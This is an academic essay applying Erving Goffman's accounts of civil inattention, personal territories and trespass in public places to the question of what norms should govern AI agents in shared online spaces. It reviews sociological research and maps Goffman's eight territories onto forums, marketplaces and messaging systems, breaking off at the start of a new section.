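# Goffman's territorial obligations in public places as a model for norms governing AI agents in shared online spaces

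## What keeps order among strangers who share a street or a shop?

Strangers who share a street or a shop keep order by meeting small, mostly unspoken obligations to one another. In a grocery, a customer types her PIN while the man behind her stands a pace back and looks away. Someone who wants to reach across the queue for milk says "sorry" first, and the person in the way shifts. No sign in the shop states these rules and few customers could list them, but anyone who leaned over the first customer's shoulder to watch her type would draw looks at once.

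The sociologist Erving Goffman (1922–1982) spent most of his working life describing conduct of this kind. Can the obligations he described guide the norms for AI agents that now share marketplaces, forums and messaging systems with people and with one another? The answer depends largely on how many of those obligations require people to see each other in person, and on whether software can follow unwritten rules. Goffman wrote nothing about such software, so every application of his work to it is an inference that needs its own justification.

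An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as posting, buying or messaging with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A shared online space is a marketplace, forum, mailing list or messaging system that people and agents can use without knowing one another. A norm is a standard of conduct that a group upholds through approval and disapproval. A tacit norm is one that people follow and enforce without having stated it. A sanction is any response that signals approval or disapproval, such as silence, exclusion or praise. A convention is a norm whose content is arbitrary. For example, drivers could keep left or right, as long as everyone on the road keeps to the same side.

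### Goffman and his evidence

Goffman was born in Canada and trained at Chicago. For his doctorate, he spent eighteen months in a crofting community on a Scottish island, as Manning recounts in *Erving Goffman and Modern Sociology*. The island was flat and had almost no vegetation, so its people could nearly always see one another. Goffman worked there part-time as an assistant washer-up and watched what people disclosed and what they hid. A few years later he moved to Washington to study the inmates of a large mental hospital.

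*Behavior in Public Places* (1963) grew partly out of the hospital work. Psychiatrists were diagnosing patients by pointing to acts that were "inappropriate in the situation". Goffman observed that this had led them to study the patient and neglect the rules and social circles the patient offended, and he took up the rules. *Relations in Public* (1971) covers pedestrian traffic, the territories people claim around themselves and the apologies they make. Its publisher describes it as a grammar of the unspoken language of public places. "The Interaction Order", his 1982 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, was published in 1983, after his death, and is his most general statement of his subject.

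Goffman's evidence was thin by the standards of most social science. For the 1963 book he drew on the hospital, the island, etiquette manuals and a file of quotations he found interesting. He warned readers that he knew mainly the conduct of the middle classes in a few regions of America, and that the book was full of unverified assertions. He thought a loose and speculative treatment of a subject was still "better than a rigorous blindness to it". That is a fair defence of a first description, but a weaker basis for telling people in other countries, or those who design software for them, what conduct is proper.

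### What people owe to a situation

Goffman used the term "interaction order" for the domain of conduct that arises when people are in one another's presence. He held that it deserved study in its own right, apart from the firms, families and classes they belong to. It requires co-presence, which means that people are near enough to perceive one another. Bergmann and Peräkylä (2024), in *The social organization of (in-)attention*, quote his earlier phrase for this condition, "an environment of mutual monitoring possibilities". Who owns the place hardly matters to the interaction order. Goffman used "public places" in the ordinary sense of places freely open to a community, but he gave the word "public" no analytical weight and studied streets and living rooms together.

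Goffman defined social order modestly, as the consequence of any set of moral norms that regulates how people pursue their objectives. The norms do not determine what those objectives are, so people in the street need not share a purpose. His example was traffic, in which drivers may go wherever they like as long as they drive there in the approved manner.

Many of these norms are what Goffman called "negatively eventful", meaning that nobody notices when a person keeps one, but somebody objects when he breaks it. If a man stands back from the till as he should, no one in the shop could report having seen him do it. An observer or a newcomer therefore learns rather little from watching people behave well. Breaches are more instructive, but they are also rarer.

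Goffman spread his account of these norms across several books and often dropped a term after using it once. Manning grouped the main assumptions under four of Goffman's terms: situational propriety, involvement, accessibility and civil inattention.

Situational propriety means that an act's meaning and acceptability depend on the setting. A marriage proposal, for example, means something different on a stage than in a church. The most general rule of propriety that Goffman could find was that people must "fit in", which rules out both imposing on others and withdrawing from them too far. Chriss (1995), in *Some Thoughts on Recent Efforts to Further Systematize Goffman*, describes an evening when he failed to fit in without breaking any rule that he knew of. He had run after a missed bus in Philadelphia and then walked, sweating and out of breath, into a dark and rather smart restaurant that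 had just opened for dinner. He asked the hostess for a menu. She looked puzzled and pointed to the far end of the room. He found no menus there and came back to find her conferring with the cashier and a man from the kitchen. When he repeated the question more carefully, she sighed with relief, because she had thought he wanted the men's room. A dishevelled man on his own had looked like a threat to the staff because they could not tell what he was there for. Chriss suspects that the scene would not have gone so far in Austin or Roanoke, but this is only his impression.

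Involvement means giving attention to whatever is going on or withholding it. A person may have a main involvement, such as a conversation, and a side involvement, such as looking at her fingernails. Some side involvements are improper. Others can hold a person only to the outward display of involvement. Smith, in *Interaction in Public Places*, gives the examples of a soldier on parade, whose mind may drift as long as his body stays disciplined, and of visitors on a hospital ward who act as though they cannot hear what is happening behind the next curtain.

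Accessibility concerns who may approach whom, and for what. Friends have wide access to each other, but strangers have some too. A passer-by may ask the time, and people generally feel bound to answer. Someone who would rather not answer can put up what Goffman called an involvement shield, which in his day was typically a newspaper. Bergmann and Peräkylä point to the phone and the notebook computer, which people use in airport lounges to show that they are busy. Smith adds that a shield makes more work for anyone who wants to approach, such as a charity worker on a high street, who may then decide not to bother.

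Civil inattention is the best known of the four. A person briefly acknowledges a stranger and then withdraws attention, to show that the stranger is not, in Goffman's words, "a target of special curiosity or design". Two people passing on a street may eye each other until they are about eight feet apart, settling by gesture who takes which side, and then lower their eyes as they pass, which Goffman called "a kind of dimming of lights". People can breach this courtesy by paying too much attention, as in the hate stare, which Goffman illustrated with the look that some white Southerners gave to Black people walking past, or too little, by treating someone as though he were not there.

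Researchers have since tried to record this behaviour on camera, with mixed results. Cary's hidden-camera studies on a university campus in 1978 found none of the distinct head movements that Goffman's description implies, though the equipment was poor. In 1983, Zuckerman and colleagues found that most lift passengers looked at the experimenter once or twice, for a median of about a third of a second. The most detailed measurements come from *Civil inattention* (2023), a field experiment by sociologists at the University of Helsinki. A woman with a small camera fixed to her chest walked a planned route through a city centre in three outfits: casual clothes, a face-covering sun hat with dark glasses, and an abaya with a niqab. The researchers sampled 100 passings for each outfit and timed the looks she received frame by frame.

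The glances that fitted Goffman's description lasted a median of 60 milliseconds, too brief for an observer on the pavement to catch. The researchers still counted looks of up to about half a second as civil, and treated looks of around a second or more as stares. Breaches were ten times as common when the woman wore the hat or the niqab as when she wore casual clothes, so strangers extend the courtesy much more reliably to people who look ordinary.

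Another of the Helsinki findings is harder to reconcile with Goffman. Many walkers did not glance at the woman at all, even on a quiet street with plenty of time to look, and neither she nor the assistant who followed her felt that anything was wrong. In about 2,000 passings, the researchers saw one person make a show of not looking. The duty not to stare thus seems much stronger than the duty to acknowledge others, at least among walkers in that city. Ignoring someone can still offend in other circumstances. In *Urban interaction ritual* (2020), Horgan drew on 326 interviews about people's latest encounter with a rude stranger and had to distinguish uncivil inattention from uncivil attention.

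### How two pedestrians avoid a collision

The glance between strangers also lets each walker judge where the other is heading. Goffman described the mechanism in *The Individual as a Unit*, the opening chapter of *Relations in Public*. He began with what he called a vehicular unit, a shell controlled by a human pilot, usually from inside. Ships and armoured cars have thick shells, bicycles and skis leave the pilot exposed, and a pedestrian's shell is clothes and skin. A traffic code is a set of rules that lets these units use the same routes independently without colliding or blocking one another.

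The code on American downtown pavements is largely informal. Walkers form two opposing streams with a dividing line near the middle, which shifts as crowds bunch up and as commuters head one way in the morning and the other way at night. People who meet head-on tend to veer right. These conventions settle most passings but not all, and the two streams break down completely at street crossings.

Suppose a woman and a man are walking toward each other where scaffolding has narrowed the pavement. Each signals a course through posture, pace and direction, which Goffman calls externalization, or body gloss. If the woman keeps to the course she has signaled, the man can predict her path and adjust to it without feeling that he has backed down from a challenge.

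Walkers also scan an oval area, long in front and narrow at the sides, and ignore people who are behind them or hidden by others. When the man comes within three or four paving squares, the woman glances at him and estimates from his speed and direction whether their paths will cross. Goffman called this a body check. She usually does it far enough away that a slight change of angle will carry her well clear and she can avoid an undignified swerve later. If their paths do not cross, she stops attending to him, and he can then come very close without causing concern. He checks her at about the same moment, and both do it almost entirely without awareness.

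But the scaffolding has put them on a collision course. The woman can wait until she sees the man looking, then move to the side nearer the wall and conspicuously stay there. To be surer, she can check that he has noticed her signal by briefly meeting his eyes or seeing where he is looking. She is then relying on an assumption Goffman stated openly, that the other person will act safely as long as he has perceived the situation. If doubt remains, the two make a brief agreement face to face, in which one signals a way past and the other signals consent. The other person will usually consent if the proposal gives them a slight advantage.

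The sequence takes little effort, since most pairs need only the glance and go further only when it leaves them uncertain. It also tolerates mistakes, because pedestrians can twist or duck at the last instant and do little damage if they collide. Motorists can't correct as late, their collisions do more damage, and one badly placed car can hold up many others. For these reasons, Goffman thought road traffic more competitive and less forbearing than foot traffic, and he noted that it relies mainly on formal rules, while pedestrians rely mainly on informal understandings. He also remarked that the thicker a unit's shell, the simpler the movements it can make. Before relying on informal understandings in another kind of traffic, one would want to know how much damage a collision does there and how late a participant can still swerve.

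Later sociologists have complained that Goffman describes what pedestrians do without showing how they manage it. Smith draws this criticism from ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people produce recognisable order in everyday settings. He argues that "keep to the right" is a label for the many practices that walkers work out together in each setting, not a rule that steers their conduct. He cites Liberman's study of students who carry on talking as they cross a busy intersection, apparently oblivious to the cars. By Goffman's logic, this might look like a challenge, or at least a refusal to exchange signals, yet the drivers do not treat it as a breach of any norm. Manning reads Goffman more generously. He thinks Goffman saw that rules do not compel anyone, and that people interpret them, dispute them, make exceptions and sometimes decide to ignore them, but he too finds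 the account of rule-following incomplete. This criticism is serious for anyone who hopes to turn the account into instructions, because a list of rules would leave out the skill of telling when a rule applies and when a departure from it is harmless.

### Why people keep to the arrangement

In "The Interaction Order" Goffman reviews two explanations of why people go along with such norms. The first is a social contract, in which everybody accepts a small inconvenience, such as a moment's wait or a slight change of course, and gets a large convenience in return. On this account the particular conventions have no value in themselves, and any others would work if everyone kept to them. The second is consensus, the traditional view in sociology, which holds that people take the rules for granted and feel that they are right. A contract theorist would suppose that the man in the grocery stands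 back because he wants the same room when his own turn comes, while a consensus theorist would suppose he thinks it wrong to crowd somebody.

Goffman argued that one cannot infer an arrangement's effect from people's motives for adhering to it, and that smooth cooperation does not prove that people think the arrangement just or value its norms. People cooperate for many reasons, and their doing so does not show that they would resist a change. He also held that appearing in public places a considerable burden on some categories of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* reports similar objections to the idea that norms exist because they are useful. A norm may well serve some goal, but it usually did not emerge for that reason, and many norms are inefficient or widely unpopular.

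The same encyclopedia entry describes another account, in which philosophers represent norms as equilibria of strategic games. These are patterns of conduct that nobody gains by abandoning alone, and self-fulfilling expectations keep them in place. The man at the till may think the custom of standing back is silly but still observe it, because he expects others to do so and to give him a hard look if he doesn't. This account accommodates most of Goffman's doubts, since it requires neither a bargain nor a shared conviction. It is also the easiest of the three to extend to AI agents, because it requires showing only that people and other agents can form reliable expectations about what an agent will do, not that the agent believes in the norm.

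These expectations can be abused, but Goffman pointed out that people who systematically violate the norms of the interaction order still depend on those norms most of the time, including some of the time when they are violating them. A mugger who offers to spare his victim in exchange for a wallet counts on the victim to understand speech and threatening gestures in the usual way, and to recognise that he is proposing a trade. The dependence is even clearer in less violent offences. A queue-jumper gains only if others are standing in line, and a pickpocket does best in a crowd where people glance at him once, see nothing odd, and let him come close.

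## What can a person claim as territory in public, and what counts as trespass?

In "The Territories of the Self", the second chapter of *Relations in Public*, Goffman described what people can claim in front of strangers, down to a place in a queue and a say in who may speak to them. Broadly, someone trespasses when he interferes with such a claim without the claimant's agreement. A pickpocket in a crowd trespasses at least twice before he touches the wallet, by standing closer than a stranger normally may and by slipping his fingers into another man's clothing. The law deals mostly with the theft, but Goffman's account also covers these earlier intrusions.

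Goffman placed claims "at the centre of social organisation", in a passage that Smith quotes. He borrowed the word "territory" from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, because people in public usually claim a field of things rather than a single item, and usually have to patrol and defend its edges themselves.

### The parts of a claim

Goffman set out six terms for analysing any claim, and all of them apply when a student hangs her coat over a library chair and goes to look for a book.

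The good is the desired object or state, here the seat and the stretch of desk in front of it. The claim is an entitlement to possess, control, use or dispose of the good. The student's claim covers little more than use, since she cannot sell the seat or keep it overnight. The claimant is the party for whom someone makes the claim, here the student herself.

While a student is away from her desk, a man moves her coat to the windowsill and puts his bag on the desk so that his wife can sit there when she arrives. The impediment is whatever threatens the student's claim, which Goffman said could be an act, a substance, a means or an agency. Moving the coat is one impediment and the bag is another. The counter-claimant, whom Goffman also called the author, is the party on whose behalf somebody makes the threat. Here that is the wife, who may know nothing about it. The agents are the people who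 act for either side. The man acts for his wife, and a reader at the next desk who looks up and says "someone's sitting there" acts for the student.

Some threats have no counter-claimant. If water drips from the ceiling onto the desk, the student loses the use of her seat even though nobody else wants it.

Goffman thought the ordinary words "victim" and "offender" were often enough for face-to-face dealings, because claimants there generally defend their own claims and offenders get in the way with their own bodies or conduct. His longer list of terms becomes useful again when someone sends a representative. If an AI agent takes a booking that a traveller had been holding, she can see what blocked her but not who gained. Applying his scheme to AI stretches it, because his agents were people, but his terms still distinguish the act, the agent that carried it out, and the party it was done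 for.

### Fixed, situational and egocentric territories

A fixed territory, such as a field, yard or house, has a set location and belongs to one claimant, whose claim the courts often support. A situational territory, such as a park bench or restaurant table, is part of the equipment of a setting, and people claim it only while they use it. The claim may last seconds or hours, and there is always room for doubt about when it starts and ends. For example, it can be unclear whether a diner who has paid the bill but not finished her water still has a claim to the table. An egocentric territory, such as a handbag, moves with the claimant, who is at its centre.

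The differences between fixed, situational and egocentric territories are matters of degree. A hotel room is a situational claim that works much like a house, and a trailer is a home that can be moved. Goffman mostly set fixed territories aside and concentrated on the other two kinds. Few people would go to court over a bench, so situational and egocentric claims depend almost entirely on other people's willingness to respect them.

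### The eight territories

Goffman's list starts with space and moves by steps to things that take up no space at all.

Personal space is the area around a person that others cannot enter without making her feel encroached upon, which leads her to show displeasure or move away. A man enters it when he sits right beside the only other passenger in a railway carriage. It extends further in front of the face than behind the head. The researcher Robert Sommer described it as "an area with invisible boundaries" that surrounds the body and that intruders may not enter. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* lists the belief that personal space is stable as one of the four. Goffman also thought that it varied, so that the same distance could be an offence at one moment and not at the next, depending on how crowded the place was, what the other person had come for and how the seats were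 arranged. Passengers packed into a lift stand close without complaint. As the lift empties they become uneasy, because each would like more room but might insult a neighbour by edging away.

A stall is a space with clear limits that a person holds completely or not at all, such as a telephone booth or a theatre seat. Most stalls are fixed in place, but some are portable, such as a beach towel. A person can leave a stall and keep her claim to it, as the student does in the library, but she cannot do this with her personal space. Use space is the area around or in front of a person that others respect because he plainly needs it for what he is doing. When a man stands looking at a painting in a gallery, other visitors walk behind him, or duck and hurry if they have to cross his view. His claim ends when he turns away from the picture.

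A turn is a claimant's place in the order in which people receive some good. At a delicatessen counter, the customer holding ticket 42 is served after 41 and before 43. Goffman pointed out that turns need a rule for ordering people and a mechanism for claiming a place in the order. "First come, first served" seems the most natural rule in Western societies, but Goffman found it odd that it ranks everybody by excluding all the usual grounds for ranking them, such as wealth or age. The claiming mechanism can be a numbered ticket, a receptionist's list or standing in line, and a person who has marked his place may often leave for a while and come back to it.

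The sheath is the skin and the clothes over it. People guard some parts of it far more closely than others. On a crowded bus, a passenger will put up with a stranger's elbow against her own but not with a hand on her face. Possessional territory consists of the objects that a person keeps around her and that people identify with her, such as gloves, a bag or a parcel. Goffman also included the dependants she has with her, so a stranger who picks up somebody's toddler without asking has trespassed on the parent too. He included things that belong to the setting but that someone is using for the moment, such as a magazine in a waiting room, and he thought control over a window or a radio might count as well.

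The information preserve is the set of facts about themselves to which people expect to control access while others are present. Goffman was not sure it was a single thing. It covers what is in a person's mind, which a nosy question threatens, as well as the contents of their pockets and letters, the facts of their biography, and what anybody nearby can see of them. Reading a message on a stranger's phone over their shoulder is a modern example of intrusion. The visible part is the hardest to protect because pedestrians have to look at one another to avoid colliding. People therefore learn to sense the difference between being looked at and being stared at, and sometimes to suspect that a look is a disguised stare.

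The conversational preserve covers two rights. A person has some control over who may summon her into talk and when, and people who are already talking may keep others from joining in or overhearing. A man who pulls up a chair to two friends deep in conversation at a café violates the second right. *Interaction's Orderliness* (2013), a chapter on Goffman's sociology, gives his general rule for the first right, which is that acquaintances who meet need a reason not to start talking, whereas strangers need a reason to start. He allowed large exceptions for police officers, priests and counter staff, who occupy exposed positions in which anyone may approach them, and for the very young and the very old, whom strangers treat as if they were always open to conversation.

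All of these territories vary with rank as well as setting. Goffman wrote that, in general, the higher a person's rank, the larger their territories and the firmer the control at the borders. In his hospital example, a charity patient might have to wait until he was dying to get a screen around his bed, while a private patient could have one for lesser reasons. Smith reports that Lyman and Scott, who published a typology of territories in 1967, also observed unequal access to "free territories", places where people can feel themselves. The list of eight therefore describes the kinds of thing a person can claim, but not how much of each she will get.

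### Markers

People can't respect a claim they don't know about. Goffman used the term "marker", again following the ethologists, for a sign that makes a claim visible, and he distinguished several kinds.

A central marker is an object used to claim the area around it. People claim a beach chair with sunglasses and a bottle of lotion, or a bar stool with a drink on the bar in front of it. The student's coat is also a central marker. A boundary marker shows the line between two neighbouring territories, such as the bar that separates two customers' shopping on a supermarket conveyor belt. The armrest between two theatre seats is also a boundary marker, but it works less well because it doesn't settle who may rest an elbow on it. An ear marker is a signature fixed in the object itself, such as a name burned into a piece of sports equipment or a brand on cattle.

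Apart from the brand, these signs are easy to remove, and anyone could push the sunglasses aside. They work because other people read them correctly and choose to respect them. A marker can therefore fail in two ways. The man in the library might mistake the coat for lost property, or he might know that somebody is coming back and ignore the marker. The student will probably be annoyed either way, but an explanation will help him only if the man has made a mistake.

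### Ways of trespassing

The most obvious way to trespass is to put one's body where it should not be. Goffman's extreme example was the Indian caste system, under which a person could pollute another merely by coming within a certain distance. A person can also trespass by touching someone else or her belongings with the hand.

Each intrusive look does less harm, in Goffman's view, but looks can come from a distance and from any direction, and the occasions for them are endless. People therefore have to control their eyes more or less constantly. *The ethics of inattention*, which treats civil inattention as a protection for privacy, argues that a stare takes nothing from a person but wrongs her by failing to respect her standing. On its reading of Goffman, an open stare treats her as a "non-person", a mere object of scrutiny. Ignoring her supposedly does the same, though the Helsinki findings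 count against that.

Sound can trespass too, as when a man takes a loud call in a quiet railway carriage and everybody in it has to listen. Talking to someone who has not agreed to talk can also be a trespass, often disguised as an acceptable request, such as asking for the time or directions. Carol Gardner, whose work *Interaction's Orderliness* and Smith both cite, studied women's experience of public places, partly through their diaries. She found that men harassed women with remarks in the street and with requests for help of this kind. The diaries showed that these violations were pervasive, which suggests that a stranger can easily invent the reason he needs to start talking. Goffman's list of trespasses also includes what bodies leave behind, such as smells and the warmth on a recently vacated seat.

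In all these cases, one person crosses into something another has claimed, which Goffman called intrusion. He distinguished this from obtrusion, in which a person presses his own claims further than others think he is entitled to. Suppose a man on a busy train puts his bag on the next seat, his feet on the one opposite and his newspaper across the table. He has not entered anyone's territory, because nobody was sitting there. But anyone who now wants a seat has to ask him to move his things, and feels like an intruder for doing so. Obtrusion is hard to deal with because the person with the better claim has to make the request.

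In everyday English, "obtrusive" also describes people who force themselves on others' notice, a sense that partly overlaps with Goffman's. The man with the loud phone call is obtrusive in both senses, because he claims more than his share of the quiet and interrupts people who were trying to read. If someone asks him to put things right, he can end the intrusion by withdrawing, but to correct the excessive claim he has to claim less from then on, and he may not believe he was claiming anything.

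### Why the same act can be an offence or a courtesy

In the grocery queue, a woman with a full trolley sees that the man behind her has one carton of milk, and she waves him ahead. She loses half a minute and he thanks her. If he had stepped in front of her without a word, she would have lost the same half-minute and had good reason to be angry.

Goffman explained that a territory does not have to remain exclusive for its owner to be treated with respect. People share their territories all the time, or give them up. Respect depends on the part a person plays in deciding what happens to her claim. Smith describes this as a profound relation between territories, control over claims and a person's sense of being a person.

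Others therefore show respect by keeping out of a person's territory, and the owner shows favour by letting somebody in, which is largely how people build relationships. Friends read each other's letters, eat from each other's plates and ask questions that would be impertinent from a stranger. Goffman observed that the acts that affirm a relationship closely resemble those that would violate a preserve between people without that relationship. He did not think this was a coincidence, because two people can hardly become close without giving up some of the barriers that normally separate them.

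A trespasser therefore does a second kind of damage. The man who pushes in front of the woman's trolley takes half a minute of her time and also her chance to let him go first. If everybody in the shop pushed in, nobody could do anyone this kindness, because no one would have a turn to give away. Counting the seconds lost would miss most of this damage. This matters for any participant that takes many small things without asking because it assumes that each is trivial and the owner would have agreed anyway. It may well be right that she would have agreed, but she still loses the chance to do the favour.

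Hospital staff can intrude deeply on a patient's personal space without meaning harm. Researchers on the use of space distinguish four zones of distance around a person. The closest, the intimate zone, is for people who are emotionally close and have permission to approach. *The perception of territory and personal space invasion among hospitalized patients* reports that staff carry out most procedures at this distance, often without the affection or permission it normally involves. A nurse can give the patient a say in the same procedure by saying what she is about to do and waiting for a nod before she lifts the blanket.

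Consent may mean little when a person is in no position to refuse, as when a patient needs his dressing changed. Even asking a stranger for consent enters her conversational preserve. Goffman had noticed this tension in an earlier essay on deference, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1982). Asking after someone's health shows concern, but it also pries. He offered no formula for deciding when the concern outweighs the prying, and there probably isn't one. People judge by how well they know each other and how the last such question was received.

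### What the definitions leave out

Goffman says people can tell that a chair is taken by a marker on it. Ethnomethodologists' objection to his account of pedestrians, that he describes what people do without analyzing how they do it, applies here too. Harvey Sacks, who studied under Goffman and later founded conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, made this objection in a lecture that Smith recounts. Sacks was discussing how two strangers can find out, through a shared glance, that both think a third person odd. When a student said that Goffman had already described this sort of incongruity, Sacks replied that Goffman talks about it but "has not analyzed how it is that you do 'an incongruity'".

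The complaint has some force because Goffman coined terms so freely. According to a note in Drew and Wootton's collection *Erving Goffman* (1988), Susan Birrell made an index card for every concept he had explicitly defined and used, and needed more than 900.

Emanuel Schegloff, Sacks's fellow student and collaborator, made a different objection in the same collection. He credited Goffman with noticing ordinary behaviour as a subject and seeing how hard it is to describe correctly. But he thought Goffman had mostly failed to keep his promise to study "moments and their men" rather than men and their moments. Because Goffman explained interaction by people's concern for face, or how others regard them, he kept returning to the psychology of individuals. Schegloff wanted to know how one act follows another, whatever anyone feels about it. Applied to the library, his approach would begin with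 the order of people's actions: the neighbour speaks, the man lifts his bag, and the coat goes back on the chair. Schegloff called his essay partial and polemical, and its discussion of face does not cover territories. If he is right, though, a participant with no face to lose could still take its proper part in such a sequence. That is much less clear on Goffman's account, in which the sequence exists to repair somebody's standing.

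Ethnomethodologists have since done some of the work that Sacks found missing. Lee and Watson filmed public places in Paris and Manchester and found that people in queues rely on categories that the queue produces, such as "next-in-line" and "back-of-queue". A woman is next in line only because of how the others are standing, and a newcomer sees this at once and joins behind the right person. Ryave and Schenkein studied people walking together in the street and showed that companions have to keep coordinating their movements for others to recognise them as a group and walk round them.

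Smith and Hall followed outreach workers who go looking for people sleeping rough. Goffman had assumed that a claimant patrols a territory he already has, but Smith and Hall found that the workers produce territory by patrolling, as they move through the city. The kind of territory also depends on who is meeting whom, so a rough sleeper and an outreach worker make something different of a place than a rough sleeper and a police officer do.

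Lee and Watson were tempted to conclude that territories are "essentially and nothing other than categorial", meaning that they consist entirely of how people classify one another and the things they see. That seems too strong for a house with a locked door, but it fits a library chair very well. A coat left on the chair reserves it at noon but looks like lost property after closing time, although neither the coat nor the chair has changed.

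In the other study, Ablitt and Smith watched a street cleaner at work and asked how he recognises that a thing belongs to someone. They drew on a distinction Sacks made after observing a police unit that towed abandoned cars. The officers had to tell cars that somebody still owned and wanted from cars that somebody might still legally own but had plainly given up. A cleaner who finds a sleeping bag and flattened cardboard in a doorway faces a similar question. Smith grants that nobody has yet fully explained how people see such things as owned, though they obviously do. The cleaner cannot apply a rule like "leave other people's belongings alone" until he has decided whether he is looking at litter or somebody's bed, and he cannot work that out from the eight definitions.

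## Do these claims carry over to places where nobody is bodily present?

There is a serious case that Goffman's obligations do not extend to places like mailing lists, where nobody is bodily present, because he derived them from the body. "The Interaction Order" argues that people can enter a social situation only by bringing their bodies with them, and that anyone else there can then hit them, rob them, block their way, stare or pry. Because this exposure is mutual, everyone has reason to be careful. A man close enough to shove a woman off the pavement is also close enough for her to shove him back or remember his face.

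Nobody can elbow or stare down an AI agent that posts to a forum, and the agent cannot touch the people who read its posts. Goffman himself seems to have treated physical presence as the standard case. Diggit Magazine's *Digital facework and the digital interaction order* quotes his remark that the telephone and the mails presumably offer "reduced versions of the primordial real thing". He had written in 1964 that one must first see a telephone talk as a departure from the norm. By that standard, a message from an AI agent is much further reduced than a call between two friends.

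The best reply is in the same address, where Goffman listed the "contact" among the basic units of the interaction order. A contact is any occasion when one person comes into another's "response presence", and he counted telephone calls and letters as well as glances in the street. Diggit Magazine, following the scholar Robert Moore, reports that Goffman left mediated talk out of his own studies for practical rather than theoretical reasons. Several of his territories do not require a shared place either. A letter can draw someone into a conversation she does not want, and anyone else who opens it without permission has pried into her affairs even if she is a hundred miles away.

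This reply shows that the claims can still apply online, but it doesn't supply a motive for respecting them. A person at a keyboard can still have a turn, a secret or a wish for quiet that others can violate. But strangers online lack the mutual exposure that gave them a reason to hold back in person. With an AI agent, only the person is exposed, because the person receiving its message still needs sleep and has limited hours in the day. Smith guesses that Goffman might have been wary of applying his ideas online and equally critical of any sharp distinction between online and offline settings.

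### What can stand in for a shared room

Some sociologists think that shared time can partly substitute for a shared place. *The Synthetic Situation* draws on research into global currency trading to describe situations in which part of what people respond to reaches them on a screen. Traders in different cities watch the same prices move and may have only seconds to act, so they can be in one another's response presence without sharing a floor. They can even come to treat the screen as a participant, responding to it much as they would to a colleague.

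That describes a live auction or a busy group chat quite well, but it suits a mailing list less, since an answer there may arrive after a week. People can still create order without interacting in real time. Sociology Lens' *Goffman and the Web* mentions a 2009 study in which Adkins and Nasarczyk used Goffman's ideas, among others, to show how users of the photo-sharing site Flickr built a social order around their pictures, though they weren't answering one another in real time.

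A person who is online is also in a physical place. *Beginnings in the telephone* describes a young woman on a train who is arguing loudly with her boyfriend by phone about intimate matters. On this account, she is "almost literally in two places at the same time" and may well regard the second, "on the telephone", as private, so she is not being shameless. The other passengers can judge her behavior only by the first place, the train. Much friction online arises in the same way, as when a message that is polite in the chat makes a phone buzz beside somebody's bed.

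Diggit Magazine calls the rules and expectations that people use online the "digital interaction order", and argues that it differs from Goffman's interaction order in who takes part. Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok also shape the interaction. Their ranking software determines who sees a post and therefore who can answer it, whereas nobody on a pavement decides which passers-by can see one another. Their design favours some kinds of message over others. Their operators also write rules and enforce them through moderators and algorithms, so many online norms are explicit, and a newcomer can read some of them before doing anything.

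The physical streets to which online spaces are compared have themselves changed. In *Goffman back in town*, Brighenti and Pavoni (2022) argue that cities now hand over to technology and regulation much of what people used to settle between themselves. When people order food through an app, for example, algorithms replace most of the improvisation and courtesy that even a brief exchange at a counter allowed. They also cite Margarethe Kusenbach's research among neighbours, which found norms that differ from those between strangers downtown. Neighbours greet one another, offer help and watch over each other's belongings, and a person who practised civil inattention toward them would seem cold. A forum where the same forty people have argued for a decade is probably more like that neighbourhood than a shopping street, so an agent that practised civil inattention there, following Goffman's best-known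 rule, could seem rude to everyone.

*Intersituativität* (2015), which compares several theories of how situations connect, is more resistant. It grants that technology severely challenges the ideas of situation, presence and action, but it bases the lasting value of studying situations on the physical and perceptible presence of "objects of knowledge". It also discusses artefacts as the congealed actions of absent people. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers on behalf of a council when none of its members are there. An AI agent is similar in that its principal may be absent when it posts. But unlike a speed bump, it writes new replies to what people say, which makes it much easier to mistake for someone who is present.

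Much of the work that applies Goffman to online life uses his theatrical model rather than his account of territories. *Backstage in the Digital Age* finds that people drop their public performance in secondary accounts, anonymous forums and encrypted messaging, though none of these is safe from intrusion. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the theatrical model to AI agents. It treats the role a prompt assigns as the front stage and the AI model's stored knowledge as a backstage repertoire, and it calls for a "sociology of machines" that would study agents as social actors. Its use of Goffman is brief. The theatrical model also concerns how a performer manages impressions, so it offers little help in deciding what an agent owes the person whose thread it has just joined.

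### Online counterparts of the eight territories

Schegloff, in *On "Opening Sequencing"*, recommends studying a new technology where it meets something researchers already understand. The wired telephone was useful to him because it brought out features of ordinary talk. The eight territories can be used in the same way, provided one looks as hard for where they don't fit as for where they do. Goffman drew none of the pairings below, and some are looser than others.

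| Territory | Forum or mailing list | Marketplace | Messaging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal space | Fails, except where members move avatars around | Fails | Fails |
| Stall | A username or profile page | A ticket held for a buyer during checkout | An invitation-only chat |
| Use space | Room in a thread for the question under discussion | Weak: the time a buyer needs to finish an order | The pause while someone is still typing |
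| Turn | A place in the moderators' queue | A place in the checkout line | The chance to answer before the next message arrives |
| Sheath | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Possessional territory | A member's posts and uploaded files | A basket, a balance, a seller's photographs | A contact list, shared files |
| Information preserve | The link between a username and a real name | Past purchases, the most a buyer would pay | What a message contains, and whether the recipient has read it |
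| Conversational preserve | Weak: control over who may tag a member | Whether a seller may write to past buyers | Who may start a chat or join one |

The sheath does not carry over to any of these spaces because text cannot touch skin or clothing. A phone vibrating in a trouser pocket comes closest, but the sender does not know where the phone is. People do describe a break-in to their account as though somebody had physically touched them, but the break-in intrudes on their possessions and private information, which already have rows in the table.

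Personal space fails to carry over to most online settings for a different reason. It depends on distances that vary by degrees, so that a stranger can come a little too near, but all members of a mailing list are equally far from one another. Personal space does apply online where there is a visible space. Macmillan's *Space and Environment*, a textbook chapter, reports that avatars use cues of distance much as people do, so the obstacle is the text format rather than being online.

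The conversational preserve applies almost fully in private messages. It is weak in an open thread, because anyone who posts there has invited replies from strangers. She is as open to approach as Goffman's counter staff, but only about the question she posted, and she may not want to discuss anything else.

Agents in an online marketplace can take turns as customers do at a delicatessen, but doing so may not share things out as well. "First come, first served" works tolerably at the delicatessen because each customer has one body and can stand in only one place, which is so obvious that Goffman had no need to state it. Someone who runs 300 copies of an agent can take 300 places in line, with every copy waiting its turn. To keep the old effect, the marketplace would have to count principals instead of places in line.

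### Stamina, storage and embarrassment

Most of the bodily checks that Goffman described are already missing when people interact online, and AI agents remove some of those that remain.

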